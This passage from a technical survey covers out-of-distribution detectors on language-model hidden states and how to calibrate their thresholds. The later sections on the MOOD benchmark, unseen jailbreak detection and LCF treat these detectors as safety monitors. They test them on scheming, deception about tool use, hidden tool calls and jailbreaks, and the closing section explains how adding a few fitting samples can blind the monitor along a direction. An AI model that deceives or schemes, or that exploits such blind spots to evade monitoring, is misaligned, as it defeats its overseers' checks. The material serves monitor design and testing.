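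A nearest-neighbour score can still be useful when the fitting prompts are sparse. In the Gaussian example, with distances computed on the original vectors, every fitting prompt is almost equally far away, and the score becomes close to the Euclidean distance from the mean plus some noise. For the usual shift with Δ = 128, a thousand prompts would give an AUROC of about 0.80 with k = 1 and 0.84 with k = 50, which is as good as a Mahalanobis score with Σ known. The pseudo-inverse reached only 0.66 with the same number of prompts. Ignoring the covariance does no harm here because the variances are equal, which makes Euclidean distance the right choice.

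### A shift hidden by one high-variance direction

Unequal variances change this. Suppose every hidden state has a component of 100 along the mean direction. Along two directions perpendicular to it, familiar prompts have standard deviations of 10 and 1. OOD prompts have the same spread, but their mean is shifted 6 units outward along the second direction.

Take the simplest cosine score first, the similarity to the mean. If a and b are a prompt's components along the two directions, this is

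100 / √(100² + a² + b²),

so it ranks prompts by a² + b². That sum averages 101 for familiar prompts and 137 for OOD prompts, but its standard deviation among familiar prompts is 141, almost all of it from a. The AUROC is about 0.66. The Mahalanobis score divides a² by 100 before adding b², so the shift counts as six standard deviations and the AUROC exceeds 0.999.

Comparing each prompt with its nearest neighbour fixes this case. A thousand prompts cover a single high-variance direction densely, so an OOD prompt has many neighbours with almost the same a, and its unusual b stands out. The fix fails when there are many such directions. With ten, the squared distance from a familiar prompt to its nearest neighbour is typically a few hundred and varies by hundreds from prompt to prompt, so a shift that adds 36 would hardly show.

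Real activations can have one dominant direction. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* plots the activations of a guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B and finds that familiar conversations lie mostly along one axis, running from safe to unsafe. Adding a Mahalanobis detector gave the largest relative gains in recall on insecure code and on deception about tool use, whose activations lay far from that axis. The gain was smaller for sycophantic answers, which lay closer to it.

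This fits the example, but the relative gains overstate the improvement because the guard model alone caught almost none of these cases. With a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, the share of insecure code caught rose from 0% to only 1.8%. The benchmark did not include cosine or nearest-neighbour scores, so it does not show whether they would have missed more.

### LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters

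Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) made the best-known case for cosine on large language models in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They tested Meta's first LLaMA models, now mainly of historical interest, and used the last token's hidden state just before the output layer.

The familiar data came from four datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), half of the banking intents in CLINC150, and half of its travel intents. For SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, the OOD texts came from other datasets (far-OOD). For the two CLINC150 sets, they came from the remaining intents in the same domain (near-OOD). The table gives AUROC for the frozen models, with the Mahalanobis score first and cosine second.

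| Familiar data | Fitting texts | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 0.991 / 0.990 | 0.992 / 0.990 | 0.994 / 0.991 | 0.991 / 0.990 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1,876 | 0.997 / 0.998 | 0.996 / 0.993 | 0.995 / 0.995 | 1.000 / 0.999 |
| CLINC150 banking | about 150 | 0.896 / 0.891 | 0.905 / 0.903 | 0.895 / 0.910 | 0.951 / 0.956 |
| CLINC150 travel | about 150 | 0.895 / 0.887 | 0.942 / 0.922 | 0.926 / 0.928 | 0.959 / 0.976 |

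The Mahalanobis and cosine scores nearly tie. Both are almost perfect on far-OOD text at every model size, so the near-OOD rows are more useful for comparing them. On near-OOD text, the Mahalanobis score is slightly ahead on the two smaller models and cosine on the two larger ones.

Liu and colleagues do not state which inverse they used or how many texts they fitted, so the numbers of fitting texts in the table are inferred. They report using the full validation sets, and their far-OOD benchmark follows Zhou and colleagues, who list 872 validation texts for SST-2 and 1,876 for 20 Newsgroups. CLINC150 has 20 validation utterances per intent and 15 intents per domain, so half a domain has 140 to 160 utterances.

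LLaMA's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions in the 7B model and 8,192 in the 65B model. Every entry in the table, including the "full" setting, therefore comes from fewer texts than dimensions, so the tied covariance had no inverse. With 150 utterances in 4,096 dimensions, a pseudo-inverse score uses fewer than 4% of the directions. It still reached about 0.9, which suggests that much of the difference between intents lies in the directions along which the fitting utterances vary most.

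Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B model to generate the class labels, using 1, 5 or 10 examples per class or the whole training set. They fitted the detectors on equally small validation sets.

| Familiar data | 1 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.500 / 0.954 | 0.878 / 0.973 | 0.967 / 0.991 | 0.993 / 0.993 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.500 / 0.991 | 0.983 / 0.991 | 0.992 / 0.996 | 0.995 / 0.993 |
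| CLINC150 banking | 0.500 / 0.905 | 0.863 / 0.962 | 0.937 / 0.968 | 0.958 / 0.964 |
| CLINC150 travel | 0.500 / 0.910 | 0.897 / 0.974 | 0.975 / 0.982 | 0.980 / 0.978 |

The four values of exactly 0.500 indicate that the Mahalanobis score used a pseudo-inverse. With one text per class, the tied covariance is zero, and so is its pseudo-inverse. Every prompt then scores zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Computing an ordinary inverse would have failed with an error. Adding a small constant to the diagonal would have turned the score into the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest fitting text, which would be unlikely to give exactly 0.500 four times. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the cosine score and whom Liu and colleagues cite for details, also use a pseudo-inverse for their Mahalanobis score.

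Shrinkage towards the average variance would not help in this extreme case, because the average variance is zero too. It could help with two or more examples per class. At five per class, cosine leads by 8 to 10 points on three of the datasets and by 1 point on 20 Newsgroups, which has more classes and so more fitting texts. Shrinkage greatly outperformed the pseudo-inverse in Talur and colleagues' small-sample RoBERTa experiments, so it might also close most of the gap on LLaMA. Liu and colleagues did not test it.

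The hidden states also change from column to column, since more examples mean more fine-tuning, so only the two scores within a cell are directly comparable. Cosine needed very little fine-tuning. With one example per class, the model classified only 53.5% of SST-2 sentences correctly, barely above chance, yet cosine reached 0.954, evidently because the model had already learned the relevant distinctions in pretraining.

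Scores that use only the model's output did badly on the frozen models. On SST-2 with the 7B model, the highest class probability reached 0.905 and the energy score 0.368, which is worse than chance. A frozen model often fails to produce the class names, so its probabilities for them mean little. After fine-tuning on the whole training set, the two scores rose to 0.947 and 0.961, still below both distances.

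Rounding affected cosine and Mahalanobis about equally. Storing the 7B model in 16-bit numbers lowered AUROC on SST-2 by at most 0.003, while 8-bit numbers lowered it from 0.991 to 0.955 for Mahalanobis and from 0.990 to 0.960 for cosine.

### Does anisotropy explain the results?

Liu and colleagues attribute cosine's success to LLaMA's hidden states being isotropic, meaning spread evenly over all directions, whereas those of older models such as BERT and RoBERTa are strongly anisotropic. They measure anisotropy by the average cosine similarity between pairs of texts. For LLaMA-7B, this was 0.473 on CLINC150, 0.553 on the banking subset and 0.531 on the travel subset. For RoBERTa-large, it was about 0.999 on all three.

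LLaMA's hidden states are less anisotropic than RoBERTa's, but their average cosine similarity of 0.5 shows that they still share a strong common direction. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average zero, with individual values typically about 0.016 above or below it.

High anisotropy also need not harm detection. Suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of a part common to all texts and an individual part perpendicular to it. If the average similarity is A and two individual parts have cosine similarity c, the full vectors have similarity

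A + (1 − A)c.

Increasing A narrows the range of the similarities without changing their order, so AUROC stays the same. At A = 0.999, all similarities lie between 0.998 and 1. In low precision, many different similarities can then round to the same value, because float16 numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart and bfloat16 numbers about 0.004 apart. Single precision preserves the order.

The paper's own comparison with RoBERTa-large gives the explanation mixed support. With the model frozen and SST-2 as the familiar data, cosine scored 0.919 and Mahalanobis 0.971, but on 20 Newsgroups both scored 0.998. If the extreme anisotropy measured on CLINC150 also holds for newsgroup posts, it did not stop cosine from working there. On the banking intents, fine-tuned RoBERTa did much worse than LLaMA with both cosine (0.793 compared with 0.964) and Mahalanobis (0.821 compared with 0.958). A common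 direction cannot explain the lower Mahalanobis result, because that score subtracts the mean. RoBERTa's hidden states probably separate those intents less well.

Average similarity also varies among larger language models, and even with the input format, as the embeddings in *Fusion Embedding* showed. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to its anisotropy, which the builder has to measure on the prompts and layer in use.

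Subtracting the mean before computing cosines corrects for a strong common direction. However, a prompt very close to the mean is then left with a short deviation that can point anywhere, so an ordinary prompt may look unlike all the others. Subtracting the mean also does not correct unequal variances, which hid the shift in the earlier example. Unequal variances show up in a plot of the eigenvalues, but not in the average similarity, which mostly reflects how far the mean lies from the origin.

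### A local score from a diffusion model

A more elaborate alternative is to learn the local shape of the distribution. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares ReSCOPED, a detector that does this, with a global Mahalanobis score that has a ridge of 0.0001. Both methods use frozen models, average the hidden states over a prompt's tokens and need no class labels.

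ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model on the familiar hidden states. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and in doing so it learns the gradient of the log-density, s(x), which points towards more probable hidden states. For each prompt, the detector computes

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / (−tr ∇s(x)),

where the denominator measures how sharply the log-density curves around x. It then estimates how common that value of T is among the fitting prompts. A value that is unusually low therefore counts as anomalous too, whereas a Mahalanobis detector normally flags only high scores.

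Although ReSCOPED inverts no matrix, it has much in common with the Mahalanobis score. If the data are Gaussian and the diffusion model is exact, with noise of standard deviation σ, the statistic becomes

[y₁²/(λ₁ + σ²)² + … + y_d²/(λ_d + σ²)²] / [1/(λ₁ + σ²) + … + 1/(λ_d + σ²)].

The denominator is the same for every prompt. The numerator weights each direction by the square of a Mahalanobis weight with a ridge of σ², so it favours low-variance directions more strongly than that Mahalanobis weight does. Barkley and colleagues fix σ at about 0.1 for all models, a value they chose on two image datasets. On non-Gaussian data, the gradient can follow the local shape of the data, which a single covariance cannot do.

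The table lists AUROC for the Mahalanobis score first and ReSCOPED second. The OOD prompts are requests outside the 150 intents for CLINC150 and texts from other sources for SST.

| Frozen model | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 / 0.815 | 0.965 / 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 / 0.856 | 0.939 / 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 / 0.861 | 0.934 / 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 / 0.900 | 0.951 / 0.949 |

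Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. On SST, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.175 with the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.002 with the largest, but on CLINC150 the scores were already equal at the smallest size. They also found that the gap shrank for image models, including on a hard near-OOD task where the average fell from 0.093 to 0.005.

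On Qwen3, the simpler score was never worse than ReSCOPED. ReSCOPED won only with BERT on CLINC150, by 0.024, and lost by up to 0.175 elsewhere. It adds only about 5.4 milliseconds per prompt for Qwen3-4B on one consumer graphics card, but it requires training and storing a network of about 8 million parameters.

These tests had plenty of data. CLINC150 has 15,000 training utterances, almost six for each of Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions, so sampling noise would reduce the Mahalanobis score's signal-to-noise ratio by only about 9%. A builder with a thousand prompts therefore can't assume the same near-tie and might find either method much worse. The result also covers only these two detectors, neither of which is a cosine or nearest-neighbour score.

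### Data depth

Statisticians have another way to say how central a point is without estimating a covariance. A data depth gives high values to points in the middle of a dataset and low values to points at its edge. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, built a detector called TRUSTED on one version, the integrated rank-weighted depth. It works as follows:

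1. Average a text's hidden states over all layers of the model.
2. Project this average, and those of the training texts in the predicted class, onto a random direction.
3. Find the share of training texts on each side of the new text, and keep the smaller share.
4. Repeat for many random directions and average the results.

A text at the centre of a symmetric class has a depth of 0.5, and one beyond all the training texts in every direction has a depth of 0. The method inverts no matrix, and computing time grows in proportion to d, n and the number of random directions.

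Using ranks makes the depth robust to a few extreme training texts. It does not make up for ignoring the covariance, though. In high dimensions, a random direction mixes all the eigenvector directions about equally, so the projected training texts have nearly the same variance whichever direction the program draws. For Gaussian data whose variance is not concentrated in a few directions, the depth is then approximately

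1/2 − arctan(R)/π,

where R is the text's Euclidean distance from the mean divided by the root-mean-square distance of the training texts. This falls steadily as R grows, so the depth ranks texts much as Euclidean distance does.

Colombo and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers with many random seeds and at several stages of training. TRUSTED had a mean AUROC of 97.0%, compared with 93.8% for the Mahalanobis score on the last layer. Most of that advantage came from averaging over layers.

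| Hidden states | Mahalanobis | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| All layers, concatenated | 90.4% | 96.1% |
| All layers, averaged | 81.2% | 97.0% |

On the last layer, the depth score was slightly less accurate than the Mahalanobis score. Adding the other layers made the depth score more accurate and the Mahalanobis score less accurate. Colombo and colleagues suggest that hidden states combined over layers are further from Gaussian. Concatenating layers would also add sampling noise because it makes d much larger, but averaging them leaves d unchanged, so noise does not obviously explain the drop to 81.2%.

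The result also depended on the familiar data. TRUSTED led by 93.8% to 86.3% on SST-2, but the Mahalanobis score led by 99.0% to 97.6% on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need. Sampling noise should have hurt the most on TREC, because the paper fits each class separately and about 4,900 training questions in six classes give an average class only slightly more questions than the models' 768 dimensions. The OOD texts there must have been distinct enough to detect anyway.

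### When leaving out the covariance costs accuracy

Euclidean distance from the mean is the simplest score that uses no covariance, and its accuracy is easy to calculate for the two spectra used so far. The table assumes 4,096 dimensions and a shift with Δ = 128 spread evenly over the whitened directions.

| Score | AUROC, equal variances | AUROC, power-law variances |
|---|---|---|
| Σ known | 0.84 | 0.84 |
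| Euclidean distance | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Sample covariance, 5,000 prompts | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Shrunk covariance, 1,000 prompts, well-chosen α | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Euclidean distance is ideal when all directions have equal variance. With the power-law variances, which resemble those of real hidden states, it does little better than chance, because a few leading directions contribute most of the distance but little of the shift. Nearest-neighbour distance may recover some of the lost performance by comparing the new prompt with prompts that match it along the leading directions, as in the example with one high-variance direction.

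Tests on a frozen BERT show a loss of this kind. Barkley and colleagues list earlier results in which Euclidean distance reached an AUROC of 0.553 on CLINC150 and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.767. The two were much closer on SST, at 0.901 and 0.933, where the OOD texts are easier to recognise. The cosine results on LLaMA were far better than one would expect from the power-law column, so the shifts in those tests must have been larger or mainly along the leading directions.

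A search over the shrinkage weight α already includes Euclidean distance, at α = 1, so scoring with it separately helps only when there are too few prompts for the search. Nearest-neighbour scores can follow several clusters without labels and so flag a prompt in the empty space between them, which no value of α makes possible.

One can combine Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scoring by whitening the hidden states with a shrunk covariance and then finding nearest neighbours among the whitened vectors. This restores the weight of the low-variance directions, and the score can still follow clusters. But it requires estimating the covariance again, so the choice of the shrinkage parameter α matters as much as before.

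Nearest-neighbour scores need less memory and computation than Mahalanobis scores when there are few prompts. A thousand hidden states with 4,096 dimensions take 16 MB in single precision, while a precision matrix takes 67 MB. Comparing a new prompt with all thousand states takes about 4 million multiplications, compared with 17 million for the Mahalanobis score. Memory and computation both grow with n, which *ReMaD* (2026) gives as a reason to avoid the method on large datasets. Memory becomes a problem when every token's hidden state is kept, since 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens would take 33 GB.

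A nearest-neighbour score may need only a random subset of the training data. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the training images, reduced k from 1,000 to 10, and got an AUROC of 84.6%, compared with 84.4% for the full set. That 1% still contained about 13,000 images, more than most prompt detectors have in their full training sets.

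## Testing the detector, setting the threshold and handling false alarms

In the experiments so far, the best estimator varied with the model, the dataset and the number of fitting prompts, so a builder has to compare the candidates on prompts from their own application. Yang, Wang and colleagues created OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for image detectors, in 2022 because comparisons without one were often unfair.

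### A fair comparison of estimators

Each ID prompt should serve only one purpose. The builder needs fitting prompts for the mean and covariance, tuning prompts for choices such as the layer and the shrinkage weight α, calibration prompts for the threshold, and test prompts for the final result. The comparison then runs as follows:

1. Set aside the tuning, calibration and test prompts, keeping near-duplicates together.
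2. Draw fitting sets of several sizes from the remaining prompts, including one size close to d, where a pseudo-inverse tends to do worst.
3. Fit every estimator to the same fitting set and choose its settings with the tuning prompts.
4. Score the same test prompts with every estimator, and report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, since far-OOD prompts rarely separate the candidates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 20 times with new random draws, and plot the average AUROC against n.

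If AUROC is still rising at the largest n, the covariance estimate is probably limiting the detector, and more prompts or a different α may help. A flat curve suggests that the hidden states or the score itself is limiting it. The language model has to stay the same as n changes, unlike in the LLaMA experiments, where more examples also meant more fine-tuning.

A detector can also get a high AUROC just because its scores track prompt length or format. The simplest control is to use each prompt's token count as a score and compute its AUROC. If length alone reaches 0.85, an AUROC of 0.88 for the Mahalanobis score is not impressive.

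Matched pairs are a stronger control. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* scored the same emails and coding questions with and without an injected instruction. In all eight combinations of model and task, longer injections tended to raise the score by less, so the extra length does not explain the detections. The names in prompts can also affect anomaly detection, which became significantly worse in EleutherAI's *mad research update* once the researchers randomised them.

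### How large a gap has to be

With a few hundred test prompts, AUROC is a rough estimate. For a true AUROC of A, with m₁ OOD and m₀ ID test prompts, a formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the squared standard error as

[A(1 − A) + (m₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m₁m₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.90 and 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.016, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.87 to 0.93. At A = 0.70, which is more typical of near-OOD prompts, it is 0.026. The formula needs only A and the two sample sizes, yet on forty datasets from drug discovery it agreed closely with a method that uses the individual scores, according to *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*.

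Suppose two estimators reach 0.90 and 0.92. If a builder tested them on different prompts, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.023, and the gap would mean little. If they scored the same prompts, much of the error is common to both, because a hard test set lowers both AUROCs. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as

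V₁ + V₂ − 2C,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two AUROCs and C is their covariance. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap falls to about 0.007, and a gap of 0.02 is nearly three standard errors. To reach a standard error of 0.005, an unpaired comparison would need about 4,100 prompts of each kind for each estimator, and a paired one only about 410.

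Paired resampling estimates the standard error of the difference between two AUROCs without a formula for their covariance. The software package *pROC* resamples the test prompts with replacement, by default keeping the numbers of ID and OOD prompts fixed. It computes both AUROCs on each new sample and records the difference. The standard deviation of these differences over 2,000 samples is the estimated standard error. If many prompts come from the same template, the program should resample whole templates, or the estimate will be too small.

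Resampling the test prompts treats the fitted detectors as fixed. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* points out that DeLong's test, a common alternative, does too. Neither method measures how the result would change with different fitting prompts, so the comparison also needs repeated fitting sets. The spread between repeats can still understate this variation if the fitting sets overlap a lot. For example, two random draws of 4,000 prompts from a pool of 5,000 share about 80% of their prompts.

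Choosing the best of many settings on the test prompts adds another error. If ten settings are equally good and their AUROCs have the same errors and correlations as above, the highest AUROC will on average be about 0.008 too high. Choosing the setting on separate tuning prompts keeps this error out of the reported result. A builder with several sources of OOD prompts can also use one for development and save the others for the final test.

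### Why a chi-squared threshold fails

The textbook threshold is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. At d = 4096, the 99th percentile is about 4,310, 5% above the mean. With a sample covariance from 10,000 prompts, scores for new in-distribution prompts average 6,940 with a standard deviation of about 200, so this threshold would flag practically all of them.

Even if Σ is known exactly, a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar prompts flags just under 40% of them when the length of the deviations varies by 10% from prompt to prompt.

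Replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution moves the difficulty elsewhere. *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails* (2026) uses a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, where smaller values of ν mean heavier tails. If D² is the squared distance, then

1 / (1 + (ν − 2)/D²)

follows a beta distribution with parameters d/2 and ν/2. At d = 4096, this puts the 99th percentile at about 7,700 for ν = 30 and 22,000 for ν = 5. The threshold therefore depends heavily on a quantity that is hard to estimate.

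We can't set the threshold from the fitting prompts' scores either, because they are much lower than the scores of new prompts. These scores can still help find contamination when n is well above d. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) compares the fitting scores with the beta distribution they would follow if the data were Gaussian, and removes outliers to get the closest match. On hidden states, a poor match could also mean that the data are not Gaussian.

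### Thresholds from held-out prompts

It is much safer to score m calibration prompts that played no part in fitting or tuning. For a new prompt, the builder computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (m + 1),

and flags the prompt if p is at or below the target false positive rate. This is a conformal p-value. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most the target. This holds for any d, any covariance estimate and any distribution of hidden states. A poor covariance makes the detector miss more OOD prompts, but it does not break this guarantee.

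Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. A builder has only one set, and it may be an unlucky one. With 200 calibration prompts and a 1% target, the detector flags a new prompt only if at most one calibration prompt scores as high. The threshold is therefore the second-highest score, and it rests on just two prompts. For a continuous score, the actual false positive rate follows a beta distribution, which gives these ranges:

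| Calibration prompts | Target | Threshold | Actual rate in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 20th-highest score | 6.7% to 13.6% |
| 200 | 1% | 2nd-highest score | 0.2% to 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20th-highest score | 0.7% to 1.4% |

About one builder in eleven who sets a 1% threshold from 200 prompts will get an actual false alarm rate above 2%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. A single threshold set at the highest of m calibration scores keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence if 0.99^m is below 0.05, which takes at least 299 prompts. With 200 prompts, even the highest score is too low to give that guarantee. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) gives a similar high-probability bound for a detector that combines several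 scores.

The guarantee fails if the calibration prompts differ from those in deployment. When LCF, the detector built on differences between layers, was calibrated on general instructions, the calibration did not work for emails or coding questions. Calibration prompts written from a few templates, or all collected in one week, can cause the same problem.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that OOD prompts left in the calibration set often push false alarms well below the target and reduce detection, because their scores rank highest. In a set of 200 prompts, two high-scoring OOD prompts are enough to determine the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, so the builder should read the highest-scoring prompts before setting the threshold.

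### Leave-one-out scores

A builder with few prompts can use leave-one-out scoring to fit and calibrate on all of them. The shortcut used for choosing α keeps the amount of computation small.

*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) describes several versions of this approach. Using n scores instead of m lowers the smallest possible p-value from 1/(m + 1) to 1/(n + 1), which allows stricter thresholds. However, the p-values become approximate and lose the exact guarantee that a separate calibration set provides.

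The approximation can be very poor if each fit leaves out many prompts. At d = 4096 with 5,000 prompts, tenfold cross-validation fits each sample covariance to 4,500 prompts, and the held-out prompts have an average score of about 45,900. The final detector, fitted to all 5,000, gives new ID prompts an average score of 22,700, so a threshold set from the cross-validated scores would flag almost nothing. With fivefold cross-validation, each covariance has no inverse because it is fitted to only 4,000 prompts, fewer than the number of dimensions. Leaving out one prompt at a time nearly removes the mismatch, and shrinkage reduces it. Hennhöfer and Preisach also describe a version that keeps all the partial fits and scores each new prompt with the same fits as the calibration prompts, but this takes more memory and computation.

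Everything the detector learns from the prompts has to be refit inside the loop, including the means, standard deviations and principal components. LCF refits only its final covariance. Its false alarm rates exceeded the 10% target in the backdoor tests, and also for jailbreaks (13% to 22%) and prompt injections (13% to 19%). Random variation alone would also have produced some rates below 10%, so the procedure is probably biased.

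### False alarms over many prompts

A false positive rate of 1% can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose a system handles 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are OOD, and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags about 1,000 familiar prompts, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of a batch's flags that are wrong, instead of the false positive rate. It requires smaller p-values when there are more prompts and fewer of them are unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. Flagging only one prompt in a batch of 1,000 with a 10% limit requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration prompts.

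Combining p-values from many prompts needs more care, because they all share one calibration set. Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time at its usual setting. Bates and colleagues show that the rate rises to 20.5% when the batch of prompts is three times the size of the calibration set.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, combine evidence over a stream of attack prompts to detect when the prompts come from an unfamiliar attack method. They project the hidden states onto at most 32 principal components. For each known method, they compute a Mahalanobis score with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, convert it to a conformal p-value, and average −log p over the last ten prompts. The detector raises an alarm only if the average for every known method stays above the threshold for three steps in a row.

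The threshold was set using only known jailbreak methods, including streams of prompts that switch from one known method to another. The detector recognised 45.8% of unseen methods. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream recognised 64.8%, but old prompts could keep affecting its decisions after the attacker changed method. Adding either version to two existing defences raised the share of otherwise successful jailbreaks sent for stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points.

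### MOOD: adding a Mahalanobis score to a guard model

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* tests whether a distance score helps a safety system catch kinds of failure that were not in its training data. It introduces a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Commercial guard models have been trained on a wide range of unsafe conversations, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data and used them only for testing.

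The Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations on safe training conversations. The combined score is

guard score + λ × Mahalanobis score.

The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so it depends on the scores of about 22 conversations. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations caught with guard models built on Gemma 2 9B. The results in the last column also use a perplexity score.

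| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
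| Attempts to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

The full average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven OOD sets alone, the Mahalanobis score raises the average from 31.3% to 38.1%. Jailbreaks account for almost two fifths of that gain. The detector still misses more than 90% of the insecure code and tool-related deception. Across the six guard models in the study, the Mahalanobis score improved the full average by 2.6 to 7.6 points.

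The gain also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the Mahalanobis score raised the guard model's average only from 33.7% to 34.9%, while at 2% it raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 1%, the same table lists an average of 43.1% with the score, not the 44.8% in the main results, which would make the gain 4.3 points instead of 6.0. Raising the guard model's false positive rate from 1% to 2% without the Mahalanobis score increased its average by 5.3 points.

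The Mahalanobis score did best with the hidden state of the guard model's last token, averaging 44.8%. Taking the maximum of each dimension over all tokens gave 40.6%, and averaging the tokens gave 39.3%. The original pretrained model gave 39.3% to 40.0% across the three methods. The researchers explain that the guard model's classifier reads only the last token, so training concentrates information about safety there. They compared these options on the OOD test sets, so the 44.8% may be slightly optimistic.

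The appendix lists the fine-tuning settings but not how the researchers estimated or inverted the covariance, or how many conversations they used. If half of the training conversations were safe and the researchers used all of them, they had about 12 conversations for each of Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions. Sampling noise would then have reduced the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 4%, so a better covariance estimate would not help much on the hardest test sets.

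The hidden states are more likely to limit the detector. The paper suggests that a model can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to identify unfamiliar inputs, and that there is no simple fix.

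### Adding harmless prompts to the fitting set

MOOD also includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis score raised it to 98.4%. When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's fitting data, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the average share of unsafe conversations caught stayed at 44.8%.

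A short derivation explains how 20 samples can have such a large effect. Suppose k new prompts all deviate from the mean by the same vector v, and let q = vᵀΣ⁻¹v be their original score. If k is much smaller than n, adding them changes the covariance to approximately

Σ + (k/n)vvᵀ.

The Sherman–Morrison formula then gives the new score as

q / (1 + kq/n).

If v is a displacement of a along a single eigenvector with variance s, the original score is a²/s and the new one is

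a² / (s + ka²/n).

The new score can't exceed n/k, however large the displacement. With n = 10,000, k = 20, a = 10 and s = 0.01, the score falls from 10,000 to about 476, because the new prompts raise the variance in that direction from 0.01 to 0.21 even though they make up only 0.2% of the data.

In 4,096 dimensions with Σ known, familiar scores have a standard deviation of about 90, so a contribution of 476 would still stand out. MOOD's familiar conversations probably vary much more. The paper gives typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100, which correspond to squared scores of 2,500 to 10,000. In a range that wide, even a contribution of a few thousand could stay below the threshold. The Swahili conversations that the detector still flagged may have been unusual in other directions that the 20 samples did not cover.

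### What the update can hide

The update makes the detector less sensitive to every displacement along v, harmless or not. In the numerical example, the update lowers the score of a prompt displaced by 20 from 40,000 to about 1,900. It also lowers the score of a prompt displaced by 10 in the opposite direction from 10,000 to 476, although the fitting data contains nothing like that prompt.

A harmful Swahili prompt deviates partly because it is in Swahili and partly because of its content. If these two parts are uncorrelated under Σ, the update reduces only the language part, so detection then depends on the content. The guard model might still catch the prompt, but its 0% false alarm rate on harmless Swahili does not show that it can recognise harmful Swahili. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged average of 44.8% does not show whether such prompts would be caught after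 the update.

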